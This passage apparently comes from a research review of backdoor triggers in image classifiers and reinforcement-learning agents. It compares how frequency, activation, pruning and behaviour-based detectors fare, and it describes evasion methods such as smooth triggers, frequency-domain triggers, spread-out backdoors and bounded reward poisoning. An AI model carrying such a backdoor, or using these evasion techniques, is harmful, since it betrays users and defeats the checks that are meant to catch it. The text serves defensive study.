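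A wall with two bricks shows why the trigger survives projection. Each image is a pair of numbers, lower brick first, with 1 for a brick that is present and 0 for one that is missing. If the ball can reach the upper brick only after destroying the lower one, normal play produces (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), but never (1, 0). The three normal images don't lie on one line, so they vary in both directions and the safe subspace is the whole plane. If an attacker removes only the upper brick, projection leaves the resulting image, (1, 0), unchanged. Its residual is zero, so the alarm does not go off either.

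The projection shows only whether images vary in a direction, not whether a particular combination of ordinary changes ever occurs. An autoencoder could in principle learn which combinations occur, but it might also learn that any brick can be missing and reproduce the gap. Neither *ORAN-DEFEND* nor Vyas and colleagues tested this. Vyas and colleagues instead examined the network's internal activity.

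### Which low-sensitivity directions the defence covers

The defence removes triggers along directions with low variance in normal images. It does not depend on visibility, so it removes a bright square in those directions as readily as a faint pattern. It also doesn't measure the policy's gain, so it can't identify a direction that normal images use but an untampered network ignores, such as the drifting clouds in the previous section. Projection would not remove a trigger along that direction.

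This gap matters mainly for stronger triggers, because a faint trigger along a high-variance direction helps an attacker little. Whether projection would stop SpecDRL depends on which kind of sensitivity its abstract refers to.

Triggers are harder to remove from directions in which normal images vary slightly. In the two-weight example, normal images had a standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01) along the trigger's direction. Bharti and colleagues' cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ would keep that direction, and with it the trigger, even though the trigger is ten standard deviations from normal. A higher cutoff would delete the trigger, along with any useful detail in directions of similar variance. A detector could instead compare the change along each direction with the normal standard deviation there. This would expose the trigger without altering the image, but none of these experiments included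 such a detector.

A real camera would make the cutoff harder to choose. Much of an Atari screen never changes, so many directions have exactly zero variance. A car's camera can record almost anything anywhere in the image, and sensor noise adds some variance in every direction, so the eigenvalues may not drop sharply where the safe subspace ends.

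## Does a trigger that people cannot see also escape automated detectors?

A trigger that people cannot see escapes some automated detectors, but rarely all of them. Detectors can look for unusual patterns in the image, in the network's internal activity or in its weights. A change too faint for people to see may still be obvious in one of these places.

### The frequency spectrum

An image's frequency spectrum describes the image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths. Low frequencies are broad stripes, which capture gradual changes such as a sky that darkens towards the top. High frequencies are fine stripes, which capture abrupt changes from one pixel to the next.

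The two-pixel camera has two frequencies. The low one is the sum of the pixels divided by √2, and the high one is their difference divided by √2. The normal image (20, 20) has the spectrum (28.3, 0), and the triggered image (24, 16) has the spectrum (28.3, 5.7). The spectrum holds the same information as the pixels, but this trigger changes only the high-frequency value, while it changes both pixels.

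Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so high frequencies are weak. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites the long-standing finding that the average spectrum of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency. Stripes half as wide have twice the frequency, so they are about a quarter as strong. In the terms used for the safe subspace, high frequencies are low-variance directions shared by most collections of photographs.

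Zeng and colleagues compared the frequency spectra of clean images with those of images carrying eight kinds of trigger, including patches, watermarks, blended pictures and nearly invisible perturbations. All eight added strong high frequencies. A patch adds them through its sharp edges. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and image generators leave fine patterns when they enlarge a small internal picture.

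They then trained a neural network to tell the spectra of clean images from those of images with generic defects, such as random blocks, noise and shadows. Its training data included none of the test triggers, but it detected 98.5 percent of triggered images on average across three image collections. A similar detector that received pixels instead of spectra detected only 1.4 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs with a white square.

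False alarms were a bigger problem than missed triggers. The accuracy figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2 percent of clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 12 percent of clean German traffic signs. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to the traffic signs, it caught at least 96 percent of each kind of trigger but flagged about 63 percent of the clean signs. Further training based on 100 clean signs cut the false-alarm rate to about 17 percent, but detection of blended pictures fell from 96 to 46 percent. A defender therefore needs clean images from the agent's own surroundings for this method too. A detector trained on photographs would probably flag every Atari screen, because the games are full of sharp edges.

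### Triggers designed with the spectrum in mind

An attacker can respond by avoiding high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues found that blurring ordinary triggers lowered the attack success rate to about 76 percent, but a specially computed smooth trigger reached 97 percent. After they retrained their detector with that smooth trigger, it correctly classified images with and without the trigger 82 percent of the time. It also caught 89 percent of images with blurred triggers it had not seen before. These results are encouraging, but a real defender would not have the attacker's smooth trigger to train with.

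Another approach is to spread a faint change over the whole image by altering chosen frequencies. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack of this kind, FTrojan, which succeeded 99.97 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. The triggered images had a PSNR of 40.9 dB and an SSIM of 0.995.

Wang and colleagues tested the trigger against STRIP, a detector that overlays other pictures on an image and flags the image if the network's prediction hardly changes. STRIP missed 77 percent of the triggered CIFAR-10 images and 98 percent of the triggered traffic signs. On the traffic signs it did worse than random flagging, catching 2 percent of the triggered images but flagging 4.1 percent of the clean ones.

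FTrojan did much worse against a later detector that examines frequencies. *Don't FREAK Out* (Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) uses the network's gradients to find the frequencies that most affect its answer. In a backdoored network, these frequencies can change sharply when the trigger is present. The detector learns the normal pattern from 160 clean images and flags any image that departs from it.

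This detector caught every FTrojan image in a test on ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4 percent. It also caught 99 percent of images from an attack that chooses frequencies according to the model's sensitivity, described in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021). The two attacks changed the images very little, with PSNRs of 45 and 50 dB. A third frequency attack, FIBA, distorted images much more (24 dB), but the detector caught fewer of its images (90 percent) and raised more false alarms (5.3 percent). Hammoud and colleagues attribute this to FIBA's use of low frequencies, on which a clean network also relies.

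The same detector failed against WaNet, Nguyen and Tran's warping attack, flagging 2.3 percent of the warped images and 2.0 percent of the clean ones. A slight warp mostly moves edges already in the image, which may be why it doesn't make the network rely on unusual frequencies.

Some attacks aim to look normal in both the image and its spectrum. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) claims to achieve this and reports that five defences failed to detect its attack. *LADDER* (2024) describes itself as the first work to consider both, although the earlier paper had made much the same claim. To show that its trigger is hidden in the spectrum, *LADDER* plots the difference between clean and triggered spectra. This is weak evidence, because a program can measure differences too small to see in a plot.

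### Looking inside the model

A defender can check the model, rather than the images, for a shortcut to one particular output. Neural Cleanse, which Kiourti and colleagues tried on Atari agents, searches for the smallest image change that produces each possible output. If one output needs a much smaller change than the rest, an attacker may have planted a shortcut. Neural Cleanse measures this difference with an anomaly index and flags the model if the index is above 2.

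Neural Cleanse measures the size of a change by adding up the changes to all pixels, which favours small patches. In the plain grey image used earlier to compare similarity measures, the bright square changed nine pixels by 100 each, for a total of 900. The faint checkerboard changed 7,056 pixels by only 4 each, but its total is 28,224. A search that minimises the total would strongly favour the square.

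*Checkerboard* (2026) reports this failure for a faint trigger spread over the whole image. The anomaly index was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a set of ImageNet photographs. A newer tool, DeBackdoor, searches among predefined types of trigger, but its reconstructions produced the attacker's label at most 7 percent of the time. FTrojan's index on CIFAR-10 was also below the threshold, at 1.85, though higher than a clean model's 1.25. Abbasi and colleagues warn that detectors tuned to compact patches can fail badly on blended triggers and those placed in chosen frequencies.

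Another method, activation clustering, uses the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes from an image before it gives an answer. The method collects the features of all training images that share a label and checks whether they form two groups. If they do, one group may be genuine members of the class and the other triggered images that the attacker gave that label. A related method, spectral signatures, looks for images whose features have extreme positions along the direction in which the class's features vary most.

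*RPP* (2026) compares these methods with several others. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the network's answer stays the same. CT trains a model on the suspect data and clean images with random labels. The random labels disrupt what the model learns about normal images but leave the link between trigger and label intact. CT therefore treats an image as suspicious if the model still gives it the label it has in the suspect data. The table shows the share of triggered images that each method caught, with the false-alarm rate in brackets. The patch comes from BadNets, an early attack that stamps a small pattern on the image.

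| Detector | Patch (BadNets) | Warp (WaNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency sensitivity (Hammoud and colleagues) | 96.6% (2.7%) | 2.3% (2.0%) |
| Activation clustering (*RPP*) | 97.8% (2.8%) | 23.1% (10.6%) |
| Spectral signatures (*RPP*) | 93.1% (5.6%) | 59.6% (8.8%) |
| SCALE-UP (*RPP*) | 100% (19.3%) | 84.2% (19.9%) |
| CT (*RPP*) | 93.9% (8.7%) | 92.6% (9.5%) |

Some detectors therefore miss the warp almost completely, while CT finds it about as reliably as it finds the patch. But CT needs the training data and the means to train a model on it, which the buyer of a finished policy doesn't have.

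A trigger can also be easy to see and hard for these methods to find. Narcissus, an attack that leaves all training labels correct, uses a trigger computed to resemble the attacker's target class. Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of only 14.9 dB for its triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 31.5 dB for WaNet. In the *RPP* comparison, activation clustering caught 9 percent of the Narcissus images and wrongly flagged 27 percent of the clean ones.

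A defender can also inspect the weights. Many image networks consist of layers of channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern wherever it appears. The weights set an upper limit on each channel's gain. Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) calculates this limit without using any images and disables channels whose limit is far above the average for their layer. If the backdoor depends on a few channels with very high gain, disabling them should also disable the backdoor.

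### Twelve attacks and 17 defences

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tests this idea by running 12 attacks against 17 defences. Four of the defences prune channels or neurons, and five retrain the model, mostly on a small set of clean images. On CIFAR-10, each attack failed against at least one of these nine defences. The table gives the attack success rates for two visible triggers and two that are hard to see. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image.

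| Attack | No defence | After CLP | Average after four pruning methods | Average after five retraining methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 100% | 49.0% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blend (visible second image) | 100% | 0.5% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 99.4% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 99.9% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |

The visible triggers survived better on average. To find out why, Xu and colleagues measured each channel's trigger-activated change, the average difference between its outputs for the same image with and without the trigger. In the backdoored models, a few channels changed much more than the rest. For each of ten attacks, disabling the channels that changed most removed the backdoor while the model remained accurate on clean images, so the backdoor depended on those channels.

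Xu and colleagues explain the difference with what is in effect the gain argument from the two-weight policy, that a fainter trigger needs a stronger response.

The pattern was less clear on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, where the study also used a different network. After CLP, WaNet still succeeded 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for BadNets. FT-SAM, a retraining method that adjusts unusually large weights, reduced WaNet's success to 0.7 percent. However, another attack, AdvDoor, stayed above 60 percent against all three defences tested there. Every attack therefore failed against at least one defence of this kind on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet200.

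Pruning and retraining also remove backdoors without showing whether the model had one. Like projection, they may be worth using on any suspect model, but the pruning methods lowered accuracy on clean images by an average of 1 to 4 percentage points for the four attacks in the table.

Xu and colleagues also designed their own attack, Grond, which spreads the backdoor more widely through the network and withstood all nine defences on CIFAR-10.

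### Footprints in the image, the features and the parameters

A footprint is a measurable difference that a backdoor leaves in the image or in the network's internal features or parameters. Tajalli and colleagues measured the footprints of ten attacks on four image collections. They ran most attacks with two amounts of tampered data, which gave 76 combinations for their main comparison on ResNet-18.

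Ten measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, quantify how much the trigger changes the image. Three more compare the network's internal features for triggered and clean images. Another three test the network's parameters for channels with an unusually high gain ceiling, a strong response to the trigger, or both.

They then ranked the 76 combinations by each measure and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the attacks in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no overall tendency either way. The middle column shows the average of the correlations computed separately within each image collection. The last column shows the correlation across all 76 combinations, with a 95 percent confidence interval.

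| Footprints compared | Within collections | All combinations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.69 | +0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Features with features | +0.61 | +0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Parameters with parameters | +0.50 | +0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Image with features | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Image with parameters | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Features with parameters | +0.42 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

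The size of a trigger's change to the image is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the backdoor leaves inside the model. The study's title, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, suggests that triggers with smaller footprints in the image leave larger ones in the model. The correlation of −0.28 between image and parameter footprints is consistent with that, but the interval for the whole sample includes zero. Tajalli and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling whole attacks, because different versions of the same attack are not independent evidence. Ten attacks are too few to establish whether hiding a trigger from view generally leaves more evidence in the parameters.

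The evidence is much clearer that no attack was the best hidden everywhere. Tajalli and colleagues ranked each attack's footprint by percentile within each image collection, from 0 for the smallest to 100 for the largest, and then averaged each attack's ranks. Adap-Patch, one of the attacks in this table, is designed to make the features of triggered and clean images overlap.

| Attack | Image | Features | Parameters |
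|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 15 | 67 | 70 |
| WaNet | 31 | 56 | 69 |
| BadNets | 37 | 70 | 69 |
| Grond | 42 | 33 | 19 |
| Adap-Patch | 57 | 23 | 52 |
| Narcissus | 89 | 37 | 38 |

BppAttack left the smallest trace in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. BppAttack changes the image far less than BadNets does, but on average the two leave traces of almost the same size inside the model, so hiding the trigger from view made little difference there.

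An attack can also fail against the type of detector it was designed to avoid. In the *RPP* comparison, activation clustering caught 92 percent of Adap-Patch images, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6 percent, even though the attack was designed to avoid forming such clusters.

### BppAttack and BadNets on CIFAR-10

One comparison used CIFAR-10 models trained on data in which 5 percent of the images contained a trigger. Both attacks succeeded at least 99.8 percent of the time, so a failed attack would not explain low detectability.

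| Measurement | BppAttack | BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (lower means a closer match) | 0.00019 | 0.0044 |
| Length of the image change | 0.525 | 2.84 |
| Trigger-activated change | 8.5 | 3.9 |

Measured by LPIPS, which only approximates human judgement, BppAttack's images were about 23 times closer to the originals. But the most responsive channel in the layer that Tajalli and colleagues examined reacted more than twice as strongly to BppAttack's trigger. Divided by the length of the image change, the response was about 12 times as large (8.5 / 0.525 compared with 3.9 / 2.84). This fits the gain argument well, although a deep network's response doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the trigger.

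Retraining the same model with a different random start typically changes this measurement by about 17 percent, too little to explain a twofold difference. BppAttack also had the higher value on the other three image collections when 5 percent of the data were triggered. With fewer triggered images in the CIFAR-10 data, however, BadNets had the higher value, at 8.0 compared with 7.5 for BppAttack. That comparison is less fair because BppAttack then succeeded only 70 percent of the time and the two attacks used different amounts of tampered data.

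The two attacks differ in more than visibility. A BadNets attacker only alters training data, whereas a BppAttack attacker also controls how the model learns. The larger response could come partly from that extra control. A cleaner test would vary the strength of one trigger and keep everything else the same.

Papers can use the same attack name for quite different images. Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 40.5 dB for BppAttack on CIFAR-10, but *3S-Attack* (2025), which used BppAttack as a comparison for a new attack, reported only 20.1 dB. The average squared pixel change was about 110 times larger in the second case. A detector's success against one version may therefore reveal little about how it would perform against the other.

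### Small footprints from failed attacks

Detectors have little to find when a network never learned the backdoor. This happened when Tajalli and colleagues moved the attacks from ResNet-18 to ViT-Small, a vision transformer. The last column shows how far triggered images are from clean ones in the transformer's features.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on ViT-Small | Feature distance on ViT-Small |
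|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 2.72 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 22.1% | 0.29 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 3.5% | 0.02 |

BppAttack barely planted a backdoor in the transformer, so its favorable feature distance there doesn't show that it can hide one well. The experiment doesn't establish why the two attacks failed. The transformer was a weaker classifier than ResNet-18, with 81 percent accuracy before any tampering compared with 95 percent, so vision transformers may not resist faint triggers in general.

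Faint triggers can also be less reliable on ResNet-18. In five training runs that differed only in their random start, WaNet's success rate ranged from 64 to 99.8 percent, while the rates for BadNets and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point. In the version with less tampering, Tajalli and colleagues also had to use more triggered CIFAR-10 images for WaNet and BppAttack, because such triggers are hard for networks to learn from a few examples.

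Failed attacks don't explain the main correlations, though. Without the 15 combinations that succeeded less than 60 percent of the time, the whole-sample correlation between image and parameters went from −0.24 to −0.32, and its interval still included zero. The correlation between features and parameters fell from 0.35 to 0.29, so attack success may account for a small part of that correlation.

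Adap-Patch and Grond had small footprints even when their backdoors worked. Tajalli and colleagues trained each of them 15 times on CIFAR-10, and 28 of the 30 models reached a success rate of at least 80 percent. In every run, Adap-Patch had a smaller feature footprint than all 28 comparison models by two of the three measures, and Grond had a smaller parameter footprint by two of three. But across all the data, the smallest footprints inside the models came with lower success rates. The smallest feature footprint belonged to an Adap-Patch model whose backdoor worked only 42 percent of the time.

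### From a footprint to a detection

Most of these measurements require information that a defender doesn't have. Trigger-activated change, for example, requires the trigger, and some feature measures require knowing which training images contain it. Of the study's measures, only the gain ceiling can be calculated from the weights alone.

That measure would be a poor way to detect backdoored models. The highest ceiling in a clean CIFAR-10 model was 6.1, compared with 6.3 for WaNet, 6.6 for BadNets and 9.4 for BppAttack. The value varies by about 17 percent between training runs, so only BppAttack's is clearly higher than the clean model's. Grond's was 3.6, well below the clean model's. CLP can still remove WaNet from a CIFAR-10 model because it compares channels within a layer and disables those with the highest ceilings, whether or not the model is unusual as a whole.

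Tajalli and colleagues also compared the footprints with the results of ten defences. Triggers with smaller footprints tended to evade a defence better when the footprint was measured in the part of the system that the defence examined. For instance, measures of features were most informative about detectors that use features. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

Some detectors can find models with faint triggers without knowing the trigger. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) improves a method called MMBD, which looks for a class whose score can exceed the others by an unusually large margin. With 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data tampered with, the improved version detected 96 percent of the WaNet models and 88 percent of the BppAttack models, compared with 98 and 66 percent for the original. Both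 methods do considerably worse when the attacker tampers with less data, and these detection rates are reported without a matching false-alarm rate. In contrast, *Lilith* (2026) reports subtle triggers on which three image-checking detectors performed close to chance.

Both kinds of result depend heavily on which attacks and defences the researchers chose. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73 percent of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Most tests used simple, visible patches, and researchers almost never tested defences against attackers who knew about them. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, Abad and colleagues found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the data, network and attack. A high detection rate for patches on small photographs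 is therefore weak evidence that the same defence would catch a faint trigger in a camera image.

All these measurements come from image classifiers. Searching each labelled class for two groups of training images does not work directly for an agent, which has no such classes, and people who download a finished policy usually have no training data to examine. Channel pruning would be easier to apply because it needs only the weights, and the standard Atari network also consists largely of channels. But losing a few points of accuracy could matter more in a game, where one wrong action changes what the agent sees next.

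## Can an agent's activations and actions reveal a hidden trigger?

An agent produces a continuing stream of observations, internal activations and actions, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per image. A backdoor has to change the agent's actions to do any harm, so a defender can watch this stream for the trigger's effects without knowing what the trigger looks like. Several detectors do this fairly well in games, but in real use most of their alarms would probably be false.

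A backdoored agent usually takes time to cause harm, which also helps the defender. Guo and Huang (2026) observed in *PolicyGuard* that backdoored Atari agents typically had to take at least seven bad actions in a row before they failed. An alarm within the first few steps would give a person or a backup program time to take over.

However, actions are harder to judge than image labels because there is often no clearly correct action. In Breakout, for example, moving the paddle left while the ball is far away does no harm, even if a trigger caused the move. Vyas and colleagues give this as one reason why backdoors in agents are hard to detect. *TMT* (2026) points out that an attack on a robot can consist entirely of plausible actions, such as neatly picking up the wrong object. A robot without a backdoor may also behave unusually when it faces an unfamiliar task.

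### Unusual activations

Projection had failed to remove the missing-brick trigger, so Vyas and colleagues looked at the network's activations instead. They used a simpler task, in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. The grid contains a wall of lava with one gap, plus three extra lava squares. The wall, gap and extra squares change position between episodes. The trigger is a cross formed by the extra squares and the wall, which makes the backdoored agent walk into the lava. Without the cross, the backdoored agent and a clean one each succeeded about 95 percent of the time.

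The cross is an in-distribution trigger made of ordinary lava squares, not a faint pixel pattern. The agent does not receive a picture in the usual sense. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) describe a closely related task in which the input is a seven-by-seven grid of codes for what each square contains. They also note that in-distribution triggers are easier to use because the attacker can arrange them in the environment without altering the signal between the sensor and the network.

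To build their detector, Vyas and colleagues recorded 64 of the network's neurons during 10,000 clean episodes and found the range that contained the middle 96 percent of each neuron's values. The detector counts the values outside these ranges and flags an episode if there are too many. A few are normal, because each neuron is outside its range 4 percent of the time in clean play.

This version flagged 92 percent of the episodes with the trigger and 3 percent of those without it. Vyas and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 in their introduction and up to 0.98 in their results. They set the ranges using only clean episodes, but they used triggered episodes to choose the best combination from nine pairs of limits, each tested with 80 cut-offs for the count. A defender without triggered episodes might choose a worse combination.

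It is also unclear whether the detector responds to the backdoor or only to an unfamiliar sight. A cross of lava is unusual for any agent, so it might cause unusual activations in a clean network too. Vyas and colleagues trained a clean agent but did not report how the detector performed on it.

### Unusual action probabilities

BehaviorGuard, the detector that Yu and colleagues developed, needs only the probabilities that the policy gives to each action. From clean runs, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability. At each later step, it measures how far the current probabilities *p* are from those means:

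drift score = ½ × the sum over all actions of ((*p* − μ) / σ)².

Suppose a car can only brake or drive on, and the probability of braking averages 0.3 in clean runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it rises to 0.6, it is three standard deviations above its mean, and the probability of driving on is three standard deviations below its mean. The drift score is ½ × (9 + 9) = 9.

BehaviorGuard scores a whole run by combining the average drift score with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean play. It raises an alarm if this combined score is higher than in 95 percent of clean runs, so about 5 percent of clean runs cause a false alarm. The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games that Yu and colleagues tested.

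The means cover whole runs, so the score compares each step with the agent's general habits, not with what the current image requires. This could be a serious weakness with very confident agents. If an agent is always certain and picks each of three actions a third of the time, every step has a drift score of 1.5, whichever action it picks. A trigger that forced one of these actions would not change the score. The Atari agents evidently weren't like this, but others might be.

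Yu and colleagues also claim that backdoored policies drift even without a trigger, because the policy must bias its probabilities for the backdoor to work reliably. The drift scores of backdoored policies were more spread out than those of clean ones in Breakout, but less spread out in a wrestling game between two simulated humanoids.

A defender may not be able to use this difference. The paper doesn't specify which policy supplies the clean runs. If they come from the suspect policy, they already include any drift that occurs without a trigger, so the score can't reveal it. If they come from a trusted policy, the defender must have one, and two honestly trained policies may also behave differently.

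BehaviorGuard is also meant to limit the damage. After five high drift scores in a row, it starts replacing about half of the agent's actions with ones from a fixed list of the most common action at each time step of the clean runs. The table shows average game scores with this defence on and off. The targeted attack makes the agent take a fixed action, and the untargeted attack makes it act at random.

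| Game | No trigger | Targeted attack | Targeted attack, defence on | Untargeted attack | Untargeted attack, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 | 213 | 495 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 | 357 | 760 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 | 717 | 1,669 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 8.1 | 20.0 |

The agents recovered completely, and most scored higher than they had without a trigger. This is surprising because the replacement actions don't depend on where the ball is. It may be because Atari games can be very repeatable, so actions that worked in earlier runs often work again. Replaying steering movements from an earlier drive would be dangerous in a car.

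Because the defence acts only after five high scores, it also can't stop a backdoor that does its harm in one step. In Bharti and colleagues' toy world, for example, a single wrong choice permanently ends the agent's income.

In three two-player contests, where the opponent's movements are the trigger and the agents do not use images, BehaviorGuard's basic method detected only 45 to 52 percent of triggered episodes at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Yu and colleagues raised this to between 88 and 92 percent by adding a measure of how abruptly the pattern of drift changes.

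### Unfamiliar combinations of observation and action

PolicyGuard checks the observation and the action together, and it doesn't need the action probabilities or access to the network. Guo and Huang first collected 20,000 episodes of clean play, then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions. The uncertainty is low for situations similar to the examples the model was fitted to and high for unfamiliar ones.

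In a simplified model with one stored example, the uncertainty at a distance *d* from the example is 1 − exp(−*d*²/γ²), where γ is the distance over which situations count as similar. The uncertainty is 0.22 at half of γ and 0.98 at twice γ. PolicyGuard measures distance between summaries of the episode so far, which a neural network produces from the observations and actions.

The model works on complete episodes, but an alarm is most useful before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore completes the current episode with the endings of many stored episodes, calculates the uncertainty at the current step in each combined episode, and averages the middle half of the results.

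Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have a higher average uncertainty than clean ones, but the proof assumes that triggered steps lie further from the clean examples. A defender would mainly want to know whether that assumption holds, so the experiments matter more than the proof. The triggers were small patches of random pixels in a corner of the screen, and the test used only the first four steps after each trigger appeared. The table compares PolicyGuard's AUROC with those of two detectors from image classification, STRIP and SCALE-UP.

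| Detector | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Average for a hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.842 | 0.868 |
| STRIP | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.917 | 0.482 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.832 | 0.843 | 0.847 | 0.476 |

STRIP did better than PolicyGuard when the network had learned the backdoor, although STRIP needs the action probabilities. In the last column, the backdoor is a separate rule outside the network that checks for the trigger and switches control to a second, harmful policy. STRIP and SCALE-UP did no better than chance against this backdoor, probably because they alter the image so that the rule no longer detects the trigger. PolicyGuard worked about as well as before because it does not alter the image and compares the agent's actions with its normal behaviour.

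Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard against the Q-Incept attack. It detected 75 percent of the triggered steps in Pong and 80 percent in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the clean steps in each game.

### Reconstructing the trigger from its effect on reward

Some defences for agents try to reconstruct the trigger, mainly from reward. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that attackers usually plant a backdoor by rewarding the harmful action whenever the trigger is present. The agent's value network, which predicts future reward, therefore learns to predict a high reward when the trigger appears. BIRD searches for an image change that raises the predicted reward, adds that change to the game and measures the reward the agent actually earns.

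The change should improve a clean agent's reward or make little difference, but a backdoored agent's real reward falls sharply even though its predicted reward rises. BIRD flags the policy if the drop in reward is at least 90 percent of the largest reward difference possible in the game.

Each test used only five backdoored policies and five clean ones. BIRD classified all ten correctly in Space Invaders and made one mistake in Qbert, flagging a clean policy as backdoored. Chen and colleagues then retrained the backdoored agents to ignore the reconstructed trigger. In Breakout, this raised the average score with the real trigger present from 8 to 269, close to the normal score of 298.

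BIRD needs a trigger-free environment. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *SHINE* that this is often unrealistic, because an attacker may have access to the same roads or simulator as the defender. SHINE instead analyses episodes where the agent failed. It estimates which steps contributed most to the failure, then looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to make the agent choose the same actions at those steps. If the same pixels matter every time, they are probably the trigger.

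The reconstructions were almost perfect for patches in three Atari games, and 20 failed episodes were enough. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger raised the average score in Space Invaders with triggers appearing from 108 to 833. Yuan and colleagues call SHINE a postmortem defence because it can only analyse an attack that has already done some damage. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) avoids this by searching for the trigger in test runs, but its triggers are sequences of moves by an opponent. It looks for the sequence that most reduces the agent's reward.

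An attacker can weaken these clues by keeping the altered rewards within limits during training, as SpecDRL does. Yu and colleagues tested another attack of this kind, measuring recovery on a scale where 0 is the agent's performance under attack and 1 is its normal performance. Recovery with BIRD fell from 0.88 for ordinary attacks to 0.64 for this one, and recovery with SHINE fell from 1.07 to 0.72. Recovery with BehaviorGuard, which doesn't use rewards, was 1.05 for ordinary attacks and 1.09 for this one. Yu and colleagues developed BehaviorGuard, so the comparison isn't independent, but the result is plausible.

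BIRD and SHINE also work only if the harm lowers the agent's reward. A delivery robot whose backdoor made it film a private room could still deliver every parcel on time and earn its full reward. There would be no drop in reward for BIRD to detect and no failed episode for SHINE to explain.

### Would these methods find a faint trigger?

None of these researchers tested a faint pattern chosen to lie in a low-sensitivity direction. For image-based agents, they used small, plainly visible patches. A patch in an unused corner has low variance and low gain, like the grey square, but they did not test faint triggers or triggers spread across the whole image.

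BehaviorGuard should be the least affected by a change of trigger. It uses only the action probabilities, so a faint trigger and a bright patch that produce the same probabilities also produce the same drift score.

PolicyGuard could lose part of its signal, because it uses the observation as well as the action. Guo and Huang came closest to testing this when they designed a patch to minimise the model's uncertainty. After they refitted the model, the AUROC in Breakout was 0.837, slightly below the original 0.869. But the attacker could change only the pixels within the patch, and a pattern over the whole image would allow far more freedom.

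Activation detectors might be good at detecting faint triggers, since a fainter trigger needs a stronger response from the network. In image classifiers, however, only some hard-to-see attacks left large traces in the features. The detector that Vyas and colleagues built has not been tested on faint triggers.

BIRD and SHINE would probably have the most trouble. Like Neural Cleanse, BIRD penalises the total size of the change, which favours small patches. It also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and this penalty is about seven times as large for the faint checkerboard described earlier as for the small bright square. SHINE discards candidate triggers that cover more than a small part of the observation, for example 5 percent, so it would reject a full-screen pattern even if it had reconstructed the pattern correctly.

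Results on visible patches may not generalise to other attacks either. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* reports a backdoor for Atari agents that evaded two leading defences.

### How many alarms are real?

Most of these tests used about as many triggered cases as clean ones. In real use, triggers would be much rarer, which makes a large difference to what an alarm means. If *q* is the share of episodes with a trigger, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

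share of alarms that are real = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose one episode in 10,000 contains a trigger and the defender uses the activation detector of Vyas and colleagues. In a million episodes, 100 contain a trigger, and the detector finds 92 of them. It also flags 3 percent of the 999,900 clean episodes, producing 29,997 false alarms. Only 92 of the 30,089 alarms are real, or about one in 327.

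The next table repeats the calculation for other shares. The last column uses a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, similar to BehaviorGuard's results in the two-player contests.

| Episodes with a trigger | Real alarms at 92% detection, 3% false alarms | Real alarms at 90% detection, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 23.7% | 47.6% |
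| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

If one episode in 10,000 is triggered, a detector that finds 92 percent of triggers would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,900 for half of its alarms to be real. Measuring a rate that low would take many tens of thousands of clean episodes.

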